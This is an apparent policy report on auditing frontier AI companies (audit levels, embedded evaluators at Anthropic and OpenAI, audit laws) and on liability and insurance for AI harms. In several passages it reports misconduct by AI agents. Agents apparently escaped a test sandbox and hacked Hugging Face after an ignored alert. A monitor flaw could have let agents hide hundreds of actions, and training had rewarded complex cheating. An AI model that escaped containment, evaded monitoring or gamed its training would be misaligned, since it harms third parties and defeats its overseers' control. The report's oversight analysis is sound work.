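At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks. She reads the monitoring policy, interviews the head of the monitoring team and makes one model misbehave 200 times in a test set-up. The monitor flags 190 of these cases. She can conclude that the monitor exists and catches most of the misconduct she tested with that model. She does not know whether another team runs agents without it, and she has taken the company's word that staff review the alerts.

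At AAL-2, the auditor has six months. She picks 500 runs at random from the company's list and finds monitoring records for 497. She also finds a serious past alert that staff closed without investigating. She can conclude that the first half of the claim is nearly true for the runs on the list and that the second half is false. She can't vouch for runs that the company left off the list. An auditor with this access to OpenAI might have found the alert of 27 June, though perhaps not before the attack.

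At AAL-3, a team can check the list itself. The company's chips worked for 100 million hours last quarter, and the runs on the list account for 99.5 million. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the missing 500,000 hours amount to less than 2% of the computing needed to train a model at the American legal threshold, so the company can't have trained a hidden frontier model with them. But at eight chips per agent, those hours could run about 2,600 agents for a day. Accounting for computing power is much better at revealing secret training than unmonitored agents. To find out where the hours went, the team would have to use its authority to examine any system.

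The audit team would still rely on the company's meters, which a determined management could falsify. At AAL-4, the chips would produce records that nobody could alter without detection, and separate teams would arrive unannounced to compare those records with the machines. The auditors could then confirm the claim even if managers had tried to cheat. Nobody can yet do this at the scale of a frontier developer.

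### How to show secrets to outsiders

Developers object that people with deep access could leak what they see or have it stolen from them. This is a serious objection, since a stolen copy of a model's weights can't be recalled. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert try to make the objection more precise in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project.

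The paper lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, circumvention of its safeguards, accidental exposure of data, theft of an assessor's login, and access that continues after the assessment ends. It matches these risks to six types of access, from sending queries to using the company's computing infrastructure. This matching makes it harder for a developer to refuse all access by citing security. An assessor who can only send queries cannot copy the weights directly, so they don't need the same restrictions as one who can open the model.

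Hurel and colleagues divide the safeguards into technical, procedural and contractual measures, and assign each to the developer, the assessor or both. The safeguards follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for a limited time, and assuming that a breach will happen.

An auditor who wants to know whether a model was trained on hacking manuals, for example, could search the training data at the developer's office, on a computer that never leaves the building, and take away only a count of matches and approved notes. Companies considering a merger already let "clean teams" read confidential files while keeping those people out of decisions that the files could improperly influence. Brundage and colleagues also suggest splitting an audit so that nobody sees all the secrets.

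Auditors also need to keep their tests secret from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that runs a test inside protected hardware, where neither side can see the other's secrets. They have tried it only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Using a company laptop is simpler, but if the company monitors it, managers may learn what the auditor is looking for.

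Outside testing also carries the risk that models will exceed the limits of a test, which is separate from the risk of spies or careless auditors. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. Assessors therefore need strong isolation for their own experiments. This risk is a weak argument for keeping the tests in-house, because OpenAI's own containment had just failed.

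The companies describe a narrower role for outside assessors than the auditing proposal does. According to Hurel and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessors can confirm that a developer's own evaluations are sound, test its safety claims by independent methods, and add skills that its staff lack. They complement the company's internal processes and do not replace them. OpenAI similarly describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation". An assessor with this brief would give a useful second opinion on the science, but would have no reason to ask why staff let a test continue after an alert.

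### What outsiders have found

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and in one from February 2026 it argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. The review shows that outsiders who depend on a company's goodwill can publish an unfavorable conclusion, although nothing obliged Anthropic to act on it.

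SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has done similar work on chemical and biological weapons. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and by October was reviewing the weapons chapter of the next, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026). Secrecy is easiest to justify here, because evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help them make one. The public must therefore rely on SecureBio's judgement. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, so readers of a favourable review can't be sure that Anthropic would have approved a damning one.

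METR and Redwood Research conducted a more intrusive review inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could study internal code and documents and question some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

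The review took three weeks, about as long as a short AAL-1 audit. Two people probably found so much in that time because they had access to the code. An outsider who could only query a model would struggle to discover what the company's monitor fails to record.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed a dangerous technical detail or an embarrassing conclusion. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

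### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

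Later that month, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes the accord's wording that companies should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because of the "or", a company could comply by paying someone to test its models, without letting anyone examine how its managers behave. CNBC also noted that nobody had settled who would fund the outsiders, how much they would see or to whom they would report.

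The companies' first proposals were cautious. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that hackers could exploit, but harder to defend for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because no software patch will correct that. According to NDTV, both companies also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

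### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under a new arrangement. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

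METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This rule addresses most of the problem in the July review at OpenAI.

The exclusion of architecture could matter because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Monitors that read the written reasoning would then be less useful, and METR might not know why.

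Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank examiner represents a public authority that the bank can't dismiss. METR has no legal right to be at Anthropic and no power to order changes.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. It has set up three tiers of access. METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier, and SecureBio is in the lowest. An evaluator in the middle tier gets more information than SecureBio and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can publicly challenge.

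Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, but its ties to Anthropic raise doubts about its independence. Anthropic says evaluators need to be independent, yet it will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they do other significant business. METR, another evaluator, has no such business to protect. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but Arthur Andersen was also a large firm, and it put too much value on its consulting work for Enron, whose accounts it audited.

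### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with its own task.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
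| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Freedom to set priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report on released models only |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said these efforts supported its commitments under the White House accord. The efforts fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.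 That check is central to an audit. Transluce's task comes closest to an audit because it will judge whether the company's tests are adequate, but most of the programme is evaluation.

Some of Transluce's terms with OpenAI are good. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which provides only the computing power, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access as it works. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete findings.

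The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a much worse term. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal-only. If Transluce had found signs of danger in that model under these terms, it could have warned the board committee but not Hugging Face or the public.

Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. Boise State Public Radio reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees may speak to the assessors. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

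An engineer who thinks her managers handled an alert badly can't tell Apollo in confidence if she is not on the approved list. She may also remember that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes that. Whoever is right, the engineer has reason to keep quiet, and Apollo may never learn which records to ask for.

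OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It is right that no standards exist, but Anthropic had agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier, so OpenAI did not have to wait for a standard before offering more.

Critics could say that a limited assessment is worse than none because it lets a company advertise independent scrutiny that hardly took place. The best defence is to disclose the assessment's limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Disclosure will help people who read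 the whole report, but not those who read only that four respected groups had been inside OpenAI.

Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo will finish around mid-March if it began when it announced its pilot. California may learn some things sooner. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the internal messages that its assessors can't see.

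### Audits required by law

Illinois is the first of the three states with frontier AI laws to require outside audits. From 2028, its law will require developers to have one every year and publish a redacted version of the report. In Illinois, this will fix the main weakness of the voluntary schemes, which is that a developer can avoid an audit by refusing to sign a contract.

A yearly audit is still slow for this industry. The attack on Hugging Face began four days after OpenAI launched the agents. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their systems. They propose reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examining major events such as a new release or a serious incident as they occur, and monitoring the models' behaviour automatically in between. The Illinois audit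 could serve as the periodic review but could not replace the examination of major events or the automatic monitoring.

Redaction will also need rules. If the developer alone decides what to remove, readers may learn as little from the published report as from the summary of the July review. Illinois could let auditors say whether they agree with each redaction, as Anthropic let METR do.

California legislators have proposed to regulate the auditors instead. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing on the breach, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies to verify the safety of developers that volunteer. A register would show buyers who an auditor is, but not whether the auditor is competent. Careless developers might not volunteer, though SB 813's sponsors hoped to attract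 them with an advantage in court.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

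These powers are closer to inspection than anything METR has, because they don't require the provider's consent. They are strongest for questions about models. Neither article gives officials a right to enter a company's offices, and an official who doesn't know that an internal message board exists won't know to demand its records. An embedded evaluator might hear about it from staff. Combining the two would be more powerful than either alone, because outside evaluators could notice problems and the authority could demand the evidence.

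### Who is qualified, and against what standard

The same few organisations appear in almost every assessment. METR has worked on Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's monitoring and the Hugging Face breach, and it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. That experience makes it a better auditor, but it also makes the companies worry that a small group could carry one developer's secrets to another. A large accounting firm can assign different people to rival clients, but a small non-profit may have only one person who understands a given problem.

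Governments could do more of the auditing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They also want to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI. They propose accreditation for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's history suggests that such a body would need strong protection from political pressure and from the firms it oversees.

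Accreditation alone would not settle what counts as adequate safety. If a developer is audited against its own policy, it can make the audit easier by promising less. Some standards for conducting assessments are starting to appear. Transluce will describe its working conditions at OpenAI according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can compare them with those of other assessments. But readers also need to know how reliable a monitor should be before a company may run thousands of agents under it, and there is no agreed figure.

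Auditors of frontier AI developers can establish whether a company did what it said, whether anyone tested a safeguard, and what happened after the last warning. They can also record what the company would not show them. A financial auditor who can't get the necessary evidence must qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw an adverse conclusion whenever a company refuses access without a good reason. Under that rule, a developer that withheld its internal messages would have to explain why or have the refusal counted against it in the published verdict.

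## Who pays for harm done by AI systems

People harmed by an AI system usually have to sue to be compensated, even if an auditor finds that the developer was careless. They sue under rules on negligence and defective products that judges developed for cars, drugs and machinery. Few AI cases have gone far enough to show how well those rules suit AI.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and was careless, and that this caused a loss the law compensates. In a product liability case, she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. California courts treat a design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that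 the benefits outweigh the risks, which helps her because the manufacturer has the test results.

Carelessness is hard to prove when nobody can explain why the product failed. An engineer can take apart a failed brake and find the worn part, but an AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, and its developer may not know why it did something. The claimant therefore has to show carelessness in the company's decisions, such as which tests it ran and which warnings it ignored.

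Causation can be even harder to prove. Suppose a patient dies from ten times the right dose of a drug, and the order was prepared by the agent of Larkfield, the invented company. The agent makes this error in 2 of every 10,000 orders, and nurses and pumps together make it in 3 of every 10,000. If the logs are gone, the chance that the agent was responsible is 40%. Civil courts generally require the claimant's account to be more likely than not, so on these figures alone the patient's family loses, as does every other family in the same position, even though Larkfield caused 40% of the deaths.

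### Hugging Face as a claimant

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an easier case than most, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents were responsible and has kept detailed records. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was negligent to continue the test after the alert of 27 June and to restart it on 7 July. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) noted that OpenAI had also chosen to run the test with reduced safeguards, in a sandbox with one remaining link to the outside.

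How people describe the failure matters because a court would find a misconfigured test environment much easier to judge than an unexpected tendency in a model. Lawfare observed that OpenAI's first account did not present the breach as negligence or as a badly configured sandbox. However, Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment.

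OpenAI both developed the models and ran the test, but Hugging Face could consider other defendants. The table gives an unofficial assessment.

| Possible defendant | Case against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as developer | It trained a model in a way that rewarded complex cheating | Proving that this training caused the attack |
| OpenAI, as operator | It ran the test with safeguards off and continued after a warning | Showing a loss that negligence law compensates |
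| ExploitGym's developers, who designed the evaluation | They included tasks that agents could not solve as intended | OpenAI decided where to run the test and with what safeguards |
| The supplier of the software through which agents escaped | Its product had a security flaw | Showing that the supplier owed a duty to a stranger, and that OpenAI's own choices do not excuse it |

The kind of loss may be the weakest part of a negligence claim. The agents broke no machines, and Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time and repairs to its security. Californian courts usually refuse negligence claims for purely economic loss, as the English court did in the Pirbright case. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court applied that rule to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

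Product liability is an even poorer fit. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold, and Hugging Face was not using it as a customer. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests relying instead on the strict liability that American courts impose for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when people do them carefully. If a court put the testing of hacking agents in that category, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. It would still have to prove its loss, and OpenAI could reply that better isolation would have made the test safe.

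A claim under the hacking laws would avoid the problem of economic loss. California's anti-hacking statute lets a computer's owner recover the cost of checking whether an intruder altered it. But the statute requires knowing access, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. If a company could escape liability under these laws whenever its AI agents acted without orders, it would be better off not watching them closely.

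### California's AB 316

California no longer allows one form of that argument. According to Metaverse Law's summary, AB 316 has, since January 2026, barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI autonomously caused the harm. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a claim by showing that the agents chose their target themselves.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. Claimants must still prove everything they had to prove before, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. OpenAI could point out, for example, that Hugging Face users had left working credentials exposed on the internet. The law also does not settle whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's, a question that may decide cases under the hacking statute.

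### The lawsuits over the breach

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences, as Jacobs reported. The Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) adds that Delangue told CNN his company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the desire to fight a long lawsuit against the largest developers. Smaller victims are unlikely to sue if a well-known technology company with good evidence won't.

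On 29 September 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a lawsuit asking a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through its agents. CNBC said the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

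To address the requirement of knowledge, LASST alleges that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one suspects. The alert of 27 June gives LASST some evidence for the claim about staff, but staff who saw agents scanning OpenAI's own network did not necessarily suspect that the agents would attack another company.

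LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, since nobody hacked its computers. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the breach. The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Private claimants cannot win damages under that law, and LASST does not ask for any.

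LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access. The word "knowingly" could limit the order's usefulness, because OpenAI might not have broken such an order in July if its staff did not know what the agents were about to do. The main benefit of the case may come before any order is made, if it gets far enough for LASST to demand internal documents.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they knowingly released a product that facilitates self-harm and violence, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In September the state asked for a temporary order against developing new models without outside supervision, citing the Hugging Face breach, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. Neither case has produced a reported ruling on who is liable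 for the breach.

### Two deaths and two chatbots

Courts have gone further in cases about people who used chatbots. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She claimed negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

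In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v Character Technologies* go ahead. The defendants had argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment and that an app was not a product. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which suggests that a company supplying the underlying technology may share liability with the company selling the app.

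The ruling only allowed the claims to continue, and it does not bind other courts. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, and did not publish the terms. As with the farmers' settlement after Pirbright, no court decided whether the design was defective or had caused a death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself. They claim negligence and strict product liability, and allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. *Raine v OpenAI* had not reached trial by the start of 2026.

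Causation is disputed in both cases. A developer can point to earlier illness, family circumstances or other websites, and nobody can test how a boy would have fared without the chatbot. The families' lawyers have to show that the conversations were a substantial cause, but not that they were the only one.

The Raines' complaint made a great deal public, including allegations that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It later added parental controls, and Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters. Publicity and pressure from politicians influenced these changes, as did the lawsuits.

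Much of this evidence came from the conversations on Adam's own phone. Chatbot users often have a copy of what the chatbot told them, while a stranger harmed by an agent may have no records at all. Hugging Face had its own server logs, but only OpenAI had a record of the agents' reasoning. For people without their own records, the right to demand documents matters as much as the rule on fault.

### The new European rules on products

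The European Union's new product liability law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left doubt about whether software was a product. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) explains that the new directive covers all software, including online services and AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless it is supplied commercially.

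A claimant must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. A court must presume that the product was defective in three situations, which Chambers' *Defective by Design* lists:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to.
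- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm. If the product is very complicated and the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect, or its link to the harm, after disclosure, she need only show that it is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

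Suppose Larkfield sold its agent to a hospital in Lyon in 2027 and a patient died there. Her family would have the hospital's record of an order for ten times the right dose. If that record shows that the agent wrote the order, the error looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume a defect. It would also presume that the defect caused her death, because a fatal overdose is a typical result of such an error. The family might win without learning why the agent misread the units.

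The case is harder if the record does not show who wrote the order. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at Larkfield's disposal, and Larkfield deleted its logs after 90 days. The family could ask for the presumption for complicated products, but they would still have to show that the agent was likely to blame. National rules on destroyed evidence might help them, but a duty to keep logs would help more.

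Manufacturers also keep the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product. AI developers are likely to use this defence often, since they can't fully predict how their models behave. A country that meets the directive's conditions may remove the defence for certain products, so the result could depend on where the victim lives.

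The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. It compensates natural persons, not companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and it does not cover property that people use only for work. If an agent destroyed someone's family photographs, that person could claim compensation, because the directive treats the loss of personal data as damage.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Delay could hurt victims, because a person generally cannot rely directly on an EU directive in a lawsuit against a private company. If a government missed the deadline, a victim would have to ask the court to read the older national law in line with the directive, or sue the government for her loss.

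### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume that a defendant's breach of a duty of care led to an AI system's output, which is the hardest step to prove when the model is opaque. The claimant would still have had to prove the breach and show that the output caused the damage.

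Companies as well as individuals could have used the proposal, and it could have covered losses that the product directive does not, such as those of a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejected. Critics thought it overlapped with the product rules and would add to companies' legal burdens. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. 27 sets of national law therefore still govern claims based on fault, and a company like Hugging Face would have to rely on those laws.

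### Losses larger than the company

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its expected liability is $2 million a year.

A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve the risk. It would spare the public $50 million a year in expected damage but save the company only $1 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. Strict liability does not change this, because the company still cannot lose more than its assets.

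The largest developers have far more than $2 billion, so the problem is smaller for them. But much of an AI company's value depends on investors' hopes for its future, and that value would vanish after a catastrophe, when the victims needed paying. Damages also come too late if the harm kills both the victims and the people who would have sued on their behalf.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. If the same kind of carelessness causes 100 accidents costing $5 million each for every catastrophe costing $100 billion, courts would have to add $1 billion to the damages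 for each small accident for the company to bear the full expected cost.

The idea gives companies a reason to take near misses seriously. But a court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the extra $1 billion is 200 times the actual loss. In 2003 the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Such large penalties would also give companies a strong reason to hide the small accidents that everyone could learn from.

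### How nuclear insurance works

Compulsory insurance deals with a shortage of assets more directly, because an insurer agrees in advance to pay. If the law required the imaginary developer to insure for $30 billion, the insurer's expected payout would be $30 million a year. The $10 million safeguard would halve the risk and save the insurer $15 million, so the developer would gain by buying it if the insurer passed on that saving in a lower premium.

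American nuclear power has the best-known liability scheme. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, far less than a serious accident could cost, and manufacturers were reluctant to build reactors. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added a government guarantee of $500 million and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later replaced most of the guarantee with money from the industry. The money now comes in layers, and the current amounts have applied since 2024.

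| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the plant where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress must decide what to do | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors, the first two layers come to a little over $16 billion. An operator pays at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years.

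The operator's cover pays even if a supplier or contractor caused the accident, so victims don't have to work out which company was responsible. In the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defence that they took reasonable care. A similar rule at Pirbright would have spared the farmers the dispute over who was to blame for the drains. But a supplier with no liability has less reason to be careful, unless the operator or a regulator checks its work.

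Every nuclear operator may have to pay for an accident at another's plant, so each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspects plants and compares their performance. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for that accident, well within the first layer of coverage. No American accident has yet required payments from the second layer.

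The main objection to the cap is that it hides a subsidy. If an accident cost $100 billion, the cap would spare operators about $84 billion. If the yearly chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, the subsidy is worth $840,000 per reactor per year, and at 1 in 10,000 it is worth $8.4 million. Nobody knows the probability well enough to say how large the subsidy is.

Removing the cap would not by itself remove the subsidy. Japan's nuclear operators have unlimited liability, but before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the law required them to arrange only 120 billion yen of cover per site. By 2016 the government's estimate of the disaster's total cost had reached 21.5 trillion yen, about 180 times as much. The operator could not have survived without public support, so in practice its liability was limited by its assets.

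### Insurance for pathogen research and AI

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed something similar for laboratories in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017). A laboratory that wanted to make a virus more transmissible would have to insure against the harm an escape could cause, so the price of its research would reflect the risk to everyone else. Funders might then choose safer experiments that answer the same question.

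The price is hard to set. Two American epidemiologists, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, estimated in 2014 that a year of such work on flu in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does this work, replied that his own laboratory would start one far less than once in 33 billion years. For a policy that paid $1 billion, the annual premium before costs and profit would be $100,000 to $1 million on the first estimate and about three cents on the second.

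AI is difficult to insure for other reasons too. A fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day, whereas insurers can cover house fires because they rarely happen on every street at once. Insurers can also learn little from past losses about a model released last month. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

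| | Nuclear plants | Risky pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability cover in the US | Yes, in two layers | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Finding the source of harm | Usually obvious | May depend on small genetic differences | Victims may not know whose agent attacked them |
| Who could share the cost | Operators of about 95 reactors | Many universities and public bodies with little spare money | A few rich companies and many small ones |
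| Main obstacle to pricing | Severe accidents are rare | Experts disagree enormously about the risk | Systems change quickly and can fail everywhere at once |

These objections do not rule out compulsory insurance for AI. Congress also had little accident data when it set insurance rules for nuclear plants in 1957. A first layer could cover ordinary harms, such as break-ins by AI agents, which insurers can soon learn something about. A second layer, shared among developers, would give each one a reason to want its rivals inspected, since it would help pay for their accidents. If five developers each owed up to $5 billion, this layer would provide up to $25 billion, enough for a severe incident but only a quarter of the losses from a $100 billion catastrophe.

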